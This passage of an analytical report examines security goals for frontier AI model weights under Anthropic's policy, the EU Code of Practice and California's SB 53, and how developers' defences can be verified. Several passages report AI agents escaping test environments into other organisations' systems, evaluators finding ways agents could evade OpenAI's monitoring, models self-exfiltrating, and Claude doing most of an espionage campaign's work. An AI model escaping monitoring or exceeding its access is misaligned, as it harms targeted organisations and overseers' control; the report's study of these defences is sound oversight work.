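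But this works only if the models are equivalent. If one developer is well ahead, a thief wants its model in particular, and better security at that company removes most of the danger. Anthropic's first promise therefore requires more of the company when it leads. The difficult cases are when a company is a few months ahead and can't be sure what its competitors have. The promise applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up, which it will seldom have about companies that keep their unreleased models secret.

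The second promise has an equally demanding condition, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. If there were four competitors, each with an 80% chance of being able to make a strong argument, the chance that all four could would be about 41%, again assuming independence. The condition becomes less likely to hold as more companies reach the frontier.

Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If two developers each promise to adopt SL4 once the other can show that it has done so, both can keep their promises forever without adopting it. They could avoid this by agreeing on a date, or one of them could adopt SL4 first. Anthropic says it hopes to set an example, and its commitment to keep the ASL-3 protections doesn't depend on what other developers do. It has no such commitment and no date for SL4, which it considers appropriate for much more dangerous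 models.

The argument about competitors is also stronger when applied to pausing than to security. A company that stops training may fall behind within months, but one that vets its staff or limits outgoing data can keep working, though more slowly. It also gets some of the benefit, because it keeps its lead over whoever would have stolen the model. The argument is weakest for sabotage, because an attacker who hides a backdoor in one company's model endangers that company's customers whether or not other developers have good security.

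Google DeepMind makes a milder version of the same argument when it says the whole field must adopt SL4. It doesn't say what it would do if the field refused.

Anthropic also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, including whether it has a significant lead and whether its competitors' arguments and its own are strong. Mowshowitz complains that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. He thinks a developer can always convince itself if it wants to release a model badly enough.

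If Anthropic decides that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it must explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to warn the public. When that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it. The extra approval makes it harder for a chief executive to use careless rivals as an excuse, but the board members and trustees still have a duty to the company.

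Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers have to make these arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Auditors and standards organisations could begin on a voluntary basis, and governments could later write the requirement into national rules. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise those rules so that developers don't compete to meet the weakest ones.

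## What do laws require a security goal to say?

The European Union regulates how developers secure their most capable models, but developers can still choose most of what goes into a security goal. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models carry "systemic risk", which broadly means they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These companies must protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber threats, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The duty comes from Article 55 of the Act.

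The Security Goal comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they obey the Act. The European Commission released it on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote the part on security, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Developers that sign it commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and they state in the Security Goal which attackers their defences are meant to withstand.

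### The wording of Measure 6.1

Measure 6.1 requires developers to define a security goal that specifies the threat actors their mitigations are "intended to protect against". The goal must include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors", and it must take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of the developers' models.

Measure 6.1 requires the developer to name attackers but not to say how capable they are. A non-state outsider could be a teenager or a criminal syndicate with a million dollars, and a company that plans to stop only the teenager has still named a non-state outsider. The measure also sets no success rate for the defences, which only have to be "intended" to stop the named attackers.

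The laws don't explicitly name states as attackers. A developer has to include states in its security goal only if it expects them to attack, though a frontier developer would find it hard to claim that it expects no such attacks.

It is less clear how much of each category a goal has to cover. On a strict reading, the goal must include every attacker the developer expects, so a company that expects a top-priority state operation has to aim to withstand one. On a looser reading, the developer has to address each category but can choose which attackers within it to cover. Anthropic's public goal leaves out sophisticated insiders and states with novel chains of zero-days, so it fits the looser reading better. (The version it gives regulators may differ.)

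The looser reading seems more practical, because probably no developer can currently withstand the strongest states, and a rule that every signatory broke from the start wouldn't be much use. But under that reading a developer can satisfy Measure 6.1 and still exclude the most dangerous attackers in every category.

The Code sets no time limit on "expected capabilities". Elsewhere, it requires developers to look 12 months ahead when they assess their safety frameworks, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. (A risk tier works much like a capability threshold.) RAND thought security against the most capable attackers might take five years, so a developer that looks only as far ahead as the Code requires could still start too late.

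### Which models the goal covers

Measure 6.1 is part of Commitment 6, which deals with risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". Sabotage isn't on this list, although tampering with a model usually requires unauthorised access.

The commitment lasts until the developer publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them, so it covers a model that is still in training and a retired one that is still on the servers.

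A model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This rule, which METR's template shares, is easy to apply to a model that is worse at everything, but harder to apply to one that is worse than the best downloadable model at mathematics, coding and law, and better at virology. Its developer could call it inferior overall, even though a thief who wanted help with viruses would have good reason to prefer it. Samwald and colleagues state that everyone should interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, and that aim favours comparing the dangerous capabilities separately.

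The exemption doesn't suit sabotage. If an attacker plants a hidden instruction in an older model that a bank still uses, the bank is at risk even though better models are free to download. Yet the exemption waives all of Commitment 6, including the checks for tampering.

### The measures behind the goal

Under Measure 6.2, a developer must put in place mitigations that meet its security goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix lists at least one measure for achieving each of its objectives.

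| Part of Appendix 4 | Examples of objectives | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 General security | Keep intruders off the network; make staff harder to trick | Multifactor login; email filtering; regular software updates |
| 4.2 Protection of the weights | Account for every copy; prevent unauthorised copying | A register of every device that stores weights; 256-bit encryption; alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
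| 4.3 Interfaces to the weights | Limit which people and programs can reach the weights | Checks of who has access at least every six months; limits on the rate of output |
| 4.4 Insiders, including AI models | Keep out planted employees; stop a model from copying itself out | Background checks; isolated environments for models; checks of training data for tampering |
| 4.5 Assurance | Confirm that the mitigations meet the goal | Outside reviews and simulated attacks |

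A developer can replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective. For instance, the listed measure against infected USB sticks is a policy on removable media. A company that instead filled every USB port with glue could argue that it had achieved the same objective, but it would have to justify this in its report to regulators.

The Code is therefore stricter about controls than about attackers. A developer whose security goal covered only amateur attackers would still have to encrypt its weights, vet the staff who can reach them and keep a register of every copy. The Code's list of controls doesn't match any of RAND's levels. It includes confidential computing, which RAND considered important for SL4, but not the two independent layers of defence in RAND's SL3 benchmark.

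Several of the measures, including confidential computing, apply only "as appropriate". The Code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A developer therefore can't call a measure inappropriate just because it is expensive, although it could argue that another measure reduces the risk as much.

Developers may also introduce the mitigations in stages, "in line with the increase in model capabilities", so a start-up with a modest model doesn't need all of them from the start. But Measure 6.2 doesn't explicitly require developers to start early on defences that take years to build.

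### The test of acceptable risk

The strongest constraint on setting a weak goal is in a different part of the Code, Commitment 4, which lets a developer go on developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. Its assessment must include a safety margin, partly to allow for attackers who get around its defences. Commitment 6 uses the same test, since the security measures are meant to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised access acceptable.

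Suppose a company believes that a state could steal its model and use it to cause a catastrophe. The looser reading of Measure 6.1 lets the company leave states out of its Security Goal, but the company must then explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. It might argue that the state is unlikely to try, or that the model would add little to what the state can already do. If it has no convincing argument, the Code requires it to improve its security or stop.

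Although this is in principle much more demanding than Measure 6.1, the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether it has met them. Regulators see the reasoning and can challenge it, but they start from the developer's account of its own model.

### What regulators and the public get to see

Before a developer puts a model on the market, it has to prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe the Security Goal, all the security mitigations, and how they meet the goal. The developer also has to explain how far the mitigations align with international standards or other guidance. Samwald and colleagues name RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example of such guidance, so a developer may use RAND's levels or a different standard.

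The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. It should therefore see details companies withhold from everyone else, such as the caveats Anthropic removed from its public list of controls.

The public gets less information. Developers have to publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they can remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. The summary must describe the security mitigations in general terms, but the Code doesn't require it to include the Security Goal. A company could therefore comply without telling its customers which attackers it plans to stop.

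A developer also has five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself out. The five days begin when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so the deadline never applies to a theft that nobody notices. The required information includes dates, damage, the chain of events and, later, the root cause. It does not specifically include who the attacker was, which the AI Office would need to know to judge whether the attack was in scope.

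### The minimum that the drafters dropped

The second draft of the Code did name a minimum attacker. It required security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" against "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors, including insider threats". It also encouraged developers to aim for SL4 or above if they expected states to try to steal from them. Readers of the first draft had wanted more concrete requirements, so the drafters chose a level and expected comments on it.

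By July 2025 the minimum had gone. Other parts of the security provisions had changed too.

| | Second draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Well-resourced non-state actors, including insiders | The developer's choice, within three broad categories |
| RAND level | SL3; SL4 or above encouraged for developers expecting state attacks | None; RAND's study is an example of guidance |
| Assets | Unreleased weights and associated assets, such as algorithmic insights | Models and their physical infrastructure |
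| AI models as a threat | Not in the security measures | Self-exfiltration and sabotage by models |
| Models weaker than a downloadable one | No exemption | Exempt |

Not all of these changes weakened the Code, since a developer that followed the second draft exactly might have prepared only for human insiders. But the removal of algorithmic insights matters, because it leaves training methods and other know-how outside the stated purpose of Commitment 6. The theft of Mistral's source code in May 2026 shows that attackers want such material.

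One argument for a minimum goal is that companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, so they may choose too weak a goal. A minimum also gives the AI Office something to compare companies against. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) includes the principle that measures should be hard to circumvent and specific enough for developers to know how to meet them. A rule that lets each company define its own goal fits this principle poorly.

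The same draft also contains the main argument against a fixed level. Oliver and colleagues wanted the Code to keep up with rapid changes in technology and to accept alternatives that are equally safe and less burdensome. RAND's SL3 benchmark dates from 2024 and was never meant as a compliance regime. A fixed level might also be too strict for a model that barely counts as carrying systemic risk, and too lax for one that could automate AI research.

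These are good objections to a fixed list of controls, but much weaker objections to naming the attackers that every developer must withstand. The drafters could have required every developer to withstand a criminal syndicate and a lone employee, and let each company work out how. That minimum wouldn't go out of date when better encryption appeared. Instead, the final Code specifies many of the controls and lets each developer decide which attackers its defences must withstand.

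### How binding the Code is

No developer has to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, explains that companies can show compliance with the AI Act by other appropriate methods. A developer that doesn't sign can therefore avoid writing a Security Goal, but it must still protect its models adequately and be able to show that it does.

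The Code's statement of objectives says that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. So a company could be exempt from Commitment 6 under the exemption for weaker models and still have the duty under Article 55 if its model carries systemic risk.

The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed, and Arab 48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Their duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. For the first year, the AI Office could talk to companies about their security but couldn't penalise them.

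The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, and order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. That is large enough to influence a security budget, though a fine that size would presumably require a serious failure.

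### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, but reports disagree about the exact day. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right for all the requests because Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

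One set of questions concerned security. According to Mondaq, it covered how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, along with outside testing and monitoring after release. Those risks overlap well with the attackers in Measure 6.1 and Appendix 4.4. The other set concerned copyright and training data. Borak counted more than 30 recipients in total, while Mondaq gives that number for the copyright questions alone, so it isn't clear how many companies had to answer the security questions. Mätzler says that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

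The AI Office can use a request of this kind to check a company's claims before deciding whether to investigate, so a request isn't an accusation. A company that gives false or misleading answers risks a fine.

By October the Commission had turned to particular incidents: the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the AI Office wrote to Anthropic and OpenAI about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In early November the AI Office sent them more questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe.

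Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained why in an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, a developer may have a security goal that covers its own models, but its staff may be unable to tell whether it is meeting that goal.

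The next step may be a formal investigation. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Models that are still in testing

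The companies may have a legal defence. The AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts therefore doubt whether the Act applies to these incidents. But according to Punto Informatico, a Commission official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

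This dispute is about agents that attacked other companies, but it also bears on theft. If the critics are right, the Act may not require any particular protection for a model before its release, even if it is the developer's most valuable one. Under the official's interpretation, the Act might apply if someone used a stolen copy of the model in Europe, but by then it would be too late for better security to help.

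For developers that signed the Code, Commitment 6 covers the whole life of a model, including the period before release. But the Code only helps companies show that they comply with the Act. If the Act doesn't apply to a model in testing, the Commission could have trouble penalising a signatory that protected it poorly.

### California's approach

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company.

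The word "modification" in California's law covers sabotage of the weights more clearly than the purpose of the EU's Commitment 6 does. California also makes developers publish their frameworks, whereas the EU Code has them send the full account to a regulator. But a developer can comply with California's law by describing its practices, without naming an attacker more precisely than "internal or external parties". Readers might learn that the company encrypts its weights and limits access, but not whether it expects to stop a criminal gang.

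As signed, SB 53 also didn't require an independent security audit. Developers have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. This is a weaker requirement, because a company that makes little use of third parties can comply by saying so.

### Two goals that satisfy Measure 6.1

An invented example shows how much freedom the EU wording leaves. A developer could write this:

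> We intend our security measures to protect our models against non-state external threats, insider threats and any other threat actors we expect. We took our models' current and expected capabilities into account when setting this goal.

It mentions every category in Measure 6.1 and both kinds of capability. It also repeats the Code's wording almost exactly, so it tells the AI Office nothing about this particular company. A different developer could write this:

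> From 1 March 2027, we will prevent these attackers from copying or altering the weights of our unpublished models: outside groups with up to ten professionals, $1 million and six months; any one employee, contractor or cloud technician, whatever their access; and our own AI agents. From 1 January 2028, when we expect our models to be useful to state weapons programmes, we will also withstand leading states' standard operations (RAND's OC4). We don't claim that we will then stop those states' top-priority operations or several insiders working together.

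The second goal admits to more gaps than the first, and commits the company to far more. The difference shows once something goes wrong.

| Event in 2028 | Under the first goal | Under the second goal |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal gang with $500,000 steals the weights in four months | The company can say that it intended to stop such gangs | The company missed its goal |
| A cloud technician working alone alters the weights | It isn't clear whether the technician is an insider, or whether the goal covers tampering | The company missed its goal |
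| A state steals the weights in a routine operation | The company can say that it didn't expect this | The company missed its goal |
| A state steals the weights in a top-priority operation | The company can say that it didn't expect this | The attack was out of scope, as the company had warned |

The two companies would also have to write different Model Reports, because Measure 7.3 requires each to explain how its mitigations meet its goal. The first could list its controls and state that it designed them with these threats in mind. The second would need evidence that a well-funded gang can't get in, that an engineer with standing access can't leave with the weights, and that its agents can't copy them out.

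A company's lawyers would probably prefer the first goal, because each precisely described attacker gives a regulator another way to show that the company fell short. The AI Office can push for more detail by asking the first company which outsiders and insiders it means, how much money and access it assumes they have, and why the risk from everyone else is acceptable.

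## How can anyone tell whether a goal has been met?

A developer that has never noticed a theft of its weights can't conclude that its defences work, because a skilled thief hides the traces. If the developer would notice only one in five thefts by a state, a state could steal its model and leave its record clean four times out of five. Outsiders know even less, because they can't see the developer's alerts and the developer keeps many details of its defences secret so that attackers can't use them. Customers and governments therefore depend on evidence from people who have inspected the defences.

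### The assurance measures in the EU Code

Appendix 4.5 of the EU Code requires developers to obtain assurance that their security mitigations meet their Security Goal. Samwald and colleagues list seven measures for doing so:

- regular security reviews by independent outsiders;
- frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the company as real intruders would;
- bug bounties for systems that face the public;
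- periodic tests of employees' integrity;
- secure channels through which outsiders can report problems;
- software that looks for intruders on all networks and devices;
- a security team that follows up the alerts.

The last two are defences, although their records can serve as evidence. The Code doesn't give numbers for "regular", "frequent" or "periodic", and the first three measures apply only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".

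The Code calls for outside security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, which the developer will presumably judge for itself. It is stricter about tests of what a model can do, which independent outsiders must carry out unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. A company could therefore rely on its own staff to check whether anyone can steal its model, even while outsiders test whether the model helps people make weapons.

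The appendix doesn't specify how strong the simulated attackers should be either. Their strength depends on the company's Security Goal, so a company whose goal covers only amateur attackers can pass a test by weak testers.

### A test team that fails to reach the weights

Suppose a developer's goal is to withstand criminal gangs at RAND's OC3 level. It hires ten experienced testers for six months and gives them $1 million for tools and expenses. Starting with no access, they try to copy a decoy file that is as large as the model weights and stored on the same servers, but they fail.

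How much a test team's failure to break in shows depends on how likely the team was to fail even against weak defences. Suppose the security chief initially thought two possibilities equally likely: strong defences, against which such a team would fail 90% of the time, and weak ones, against which it would fail 40% of the time. After one failed attack, the chance that the defences are strong is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%. If three independent teams fail, the chance rises to about 92%, but it rises less if they all try the same tricks.

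So the developer has fairly good evidence about gangs of that size, and some evidence about weaker outsiders. It has learned almost nothing about insiders, because the team started from outside.

The test team's failure to break in is no evidence that the defences would stop a state, because the team never tried a state's methods, such as using a large stock of zero-days or ordering a supplier to cooperate. The team would have failed whether or not those methods work. If a state had a 90% chance of success whether the defences were strong or weak, its chance is still 90% after the test.

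Testers also follow rules that criminals ignore. They can't threaten an engineer's family or break into a supplier that hasn't agreed to the test, and the developer may forbid them to touch fragile systems. The developer can partly make up for this by giving testers what an attacker might have gained, such as an employee's password or control of a laptop, and seeing how far they get. It can use the same method to test a single defence against a state. For example, it could switch off its monitoring software, as if a zero-day had broken it, and check whether the hardware limit on outgoing data still works. Testing the whole defence against a state probably requires a government's own hackers, as the Institute for Progress has proposed.

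A developer's claim to have passed a penetration test means little unless the developer also reports the testing team's size, time, budget, starting access and restrictions. Without those details, the test could have been one consultant working for a week. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that "world-class" testers simulate attacks on its protections for model weights, but its report didn't give these details or the results.

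### What other evidence can show

Other forms of evidence also tell a developer more about some attackers than others.

| Evidence | Outsiders short of a state | Insiders | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Finds flaws in public systems | Very little | Very little, since states keep their best flaws secret |
| Integrity tests | Show whether staff resist simple tricks and bribes | Show how ordinary staff behave, but not a careful spy | Very little about planted or threatened staff |
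| Independent review | Can find gaps in design and practice | Can check who has access and whether anyone watches them | Can find missing defences, but can't show that the existing ones would hold |
| Certification | Shows that basic controls exist and that the company maintains them | Shows that access rules exist | Almost nothing |
| Structured written argument | Joins the other evidence together | The same | Reveals which claims rest on assumptions |

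A bug bounty is cheap because the company pays only for flaws that people report. The three Hacktron researchers who got into OpenAI accounts in July 2026 were hoping for such a reward. But a lack of reports is hard to interpret, since it may mean that there are no flaws, that nobody looked, or that someone found a flaw and sold it elsewhere for more. It also matters what a bounty pays for. The programme that Anthropic describes in most detail rewards jailbreaks, which matter for misuse by customers but don't show whether someone can steal the weights.

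In an integrity test, a tester might pose as a recruiter and offer an engineer money for a confidential file, or ask an employee to scan a colleague's badge, as someone did for Linwei Ding. The developer learns how many people refuse and how many report the approach, but it is unlikely to catch a particular thief. If three of the 400 people with access are disloyal and the company tests 40 of the 400 at random, the chance of testing at least one of the three is about 27%. A planted spy would probably report the fake bribe at once to look loyal. Employees may also trust the company less if they discover that it tried to trick them.

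The developer can learn more by testing its controls than by testing its employees' loyalty. It can ask a trusted engineer with standing access to try to take a decoy file out of the building unnoticed. If she succeeds, a disloyal colleague with the same access probably could too. The developer can also give the same task to one of its AI agents.

Neither ISO 27001 nor SOC 2 specifies how capable an attacker a company must withstand, so a company that aims to stop amateurs and one that aims to stop states could hold the same certificates. For ISO 27001, an auditor checks that a company has a working system for assessing its information security risks, choosing controls and correcting failures. For a SOC 2 Type 2 report, an auditor checks whether controls worked as described over a period, usually several months. Anthropic had both by May 2025, along with ISO 42001, which concerns the management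 of AI, and a cloud security certificate. These help guard against sloppiness, which causes many break-ins.

A structured written argument, often called a safety case or assurance case, starts with the claim the developer wants to prove and breaks it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. For the company in the example, the main claim is that a ten-person gang can't copy the weights within six months. That is true only if the company knows where every copy is, every route to those copies has a defence, and the tests covered each route. A critic can then challenge a particular step. If the company's register of copies missed one on an old research server, the main claim fails, however well the testers did elsewhere.

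The EU Code comes close to requiring a full argument that the defences would work, because the Model Report has to explain how the mitigations meet the goal. Anthropic's May 2025 report uses a simpler format, a table that lists its security measures beside the criteria in its own standard. The table shows that the company did something about each criterion, but it doesn't explain why those measures would stop a criminal gang. A full argument would be more useful, but a company writes one to persuade, so somebody independent needs to check it for holes.

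### What outsiders have been able to read

There is little published evidence about frontier developers' security, and most of it comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic says outside audits of its first design for the ASL-3 controls produced "important suggestions" for improving them, but it didn't publish the suggestions or name the auditors. Its August 2026 Risk Report gave more detail but left out some of the caveats.

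The most informative outside review so far concerned a developer's own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several ways agents could have escaped monitoring or security restrictions. This is useful evidence about AI models as insiders, but it doesn't show whether a gang or a state could steal the weights.

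The terms of the review limited what the public could learn from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI had expanded it by the time they published their summary on 22 October.

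OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes plans to study whether models secretly act against their developers' intentions and whether monitoring would catch them, but no plans to test the company's defences against human thieves.

Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. It chose the consulting company Accenture as the first evaluator, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and will pay for the work. But the two companies already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that such evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do the job well, but if its report is critical, it could lose other business with Anthropic as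 well as the evaluation fee.

Outside raters of developers' security avoid this conflict but usually lack access. Anthropic made this objection to RAND's assessments in December 2026, and Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force called her own estimate of developers' security levels a personal impression. A rater who relies on public information may also score a frank company lower than a secretive one, because the frank company has published its weaknesses.

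### What other industries have learned

Other industries had to solve a similar problem. The public can't inspect a nuclear plant's security, for example. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared US rules for nuclear power, chemicals, health care, electricity, payment cards and government contractors, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They identified four elements that a system of security rules needs, and found that security gaps were more frequent where one of them was weak.

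| Element | Example from another industry | AI security in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and institutional capacity | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects reactors | The EU's AI Office has legal powers but little experience of using them; US oversight relies mostly on voluntary promises and state laws |
| Security requirements | High-risk chemical plants had to meet 18 performance standards | The EU Code lists controls but lets developers choose the attackers |
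| Verification | Nuclear inspectors concentrate on plants with repeated or serious incidents | Developers mostly check themselves; the European Commission can demand documents and test models |
| Enforcement | A reactor operator can lose its licence | The Commission can fine companies; the accord that leading US developers signed at the White House, which promises outside auditors, is voluntary |

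Europe has the beginnings of all four. Verification is probably the weakest, and the RAND study contains strong evidence that it matters. The US government at first relied mainly on health care organisations to assess how well they protected patients' records. When officials audited a sample, they found many lacked basic safeguards. The Department of Defense let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found that some lacked even multifactor login. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work.

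Independent checks can fail too. Payment card companies use automated scans to help decide whether a business should receive a security certificate. According to Mitch and colleagues, some scanners missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. An AI developer that passes a poor test has the same problem as one that assesses its own security, but its customers may trust the result more.

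A regulator's capacity to check compliance depends partly on how many organisations it oversees. The US health care rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the office that enforces them had 60 investigators. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a regulator could inspect them all. But it would struggle to find inspectors who understand both AI systems and the best attackers, because developers want to hire the same people.

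The security rules for chemical plants are the closest model for a security goal. They set outcomes, such as deterring theft, and each plant proposed how to achieve them in a plan that officials then reviewed. This approach suits AI developers, whose systems differ and change quickly, but it works only if the reviewer can reject a weak plan. It also needs lasting political support. Officials did not revise the programme's cybersecurity guidance for more than a decade, and its legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it.

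Mitch and colleagues sketch three possible systems for AI: mandatory government standards, approval for developers that sell to the federal government, and certification run by the industry. Only the mandatory system includes penetration tests by the government and explicit goals for stopping attacks by states. Mitch and colleagues expect it to provide the most security and to burden companies the most. That ranking is a judgement, because too little public data was available to show which existing systems had produced the best security. They also spoke to relatively few current employees of AI developers.

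### Inspection behind closed doors

The obvious way around the problem of secrecy is confidential inspection, in which an inspector sees the details and tells the public only the conclusion, as financial auditors do with company accounts. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors get deep access to developers' systems, records and staff. Boards and, in some cases, regulators would read the full report, while everyone else would get a summary. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from the plan.

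One proposal describes four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. It recommends the first level, the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and wants the leading developers to reach the second soon. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at the organisation as a whole. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels aren't feasible yet. For now, an auditor could approve a developer's defences without knowing that the company had concealed a badly protected copy of the weights.

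Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and want each finding to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true. In the earlier example, the test team's result might lapse when the developer moves its weights to a new cloud provider. Krywko, writing about AI audits in general in the *Scientific American* article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, says the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

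The main objection to inspection is that it gives more people access. In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues use this case to illustrate accidental exposure. The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take secrets to rivals.

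This is a serious objection to handing out copies of a model, but a weaker one to inspecting its security. An inspector can check locks, access records and network limits without reading the weights, and a test team can try to steal a decoy instead of the real weights. At OpenAI, the evaluators had an escort on site and used company devices that never left the premises. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar principles, such as giving evaluators only the access they need and ending it on a fixed date.

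On a rough estimate, inspection often seems worth the added risk. Suppose five inspectors do get access to the weights, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. Together they add about a quarter of a percentage point to the yearly risk of theft. If their advice cuts the risk of theft by anyone else from 5% to 4%, the developer is safer overall. If they find nothing that its own staff had missed, the developer is slightly less safe.

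The inspectors' reports create a separate danger, because a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help a thief plan an attack. The risk grows if one inspector visits every developer, because a break-in at the inspector's office could then reveal all the developers' weaknesses. Hurel and colleagues' study doesn't cover access by government regulators, yet the EU's AI Office already receives unredacted reports on the security of the models it supervises.

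## When and how are security goals revised?

A security goal goes out of date when the model becomes more valuable to steal, when attackers become more capable, or when an incident disproves one of the developer's assumptions. The developer's own tests may show that the model has become more valuable, but improvements in attackers' abilities are harder to notice because attackers don't publish what they have learned to do.

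### When the model becomes more worth stealing

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic first wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. In an amendment filed on 10 November 2026, the company wrote that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the amendment concerns where the company is heading. Basing the decision on expected models is sensible when defences take years to build.

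The decision may still have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, almost four months passed before Anthropic announced the crossing. The threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, which is much easier to measure afterwards than at the time.

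Crossing the threshold was the clearest sign yet that Anthropic's models had become more valuable to a thief, but it didn't automatically add any attackers to the company's security goal. Under Anthropic's policy, the promises about competitors apply once a model crosses the threshold. An outside reviewer must also examine any Risk Report that covers such a model and leaves out important information. RAND's SL4 remains advice to the industry.

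### When attackers become more capable

In 2024, RAND defined its grades of attacker by their number of people, time and budget. AI tools increase what ten people can do in six months, so a goal can become harder to meet even if its wording stays the same.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. If people did 10–20% of the work, each person accomplished five to ten times as much as they would have without Claude. That probably overstates the gain, because some of Claude's work was useless, such as when it reported passwords that didn't work.

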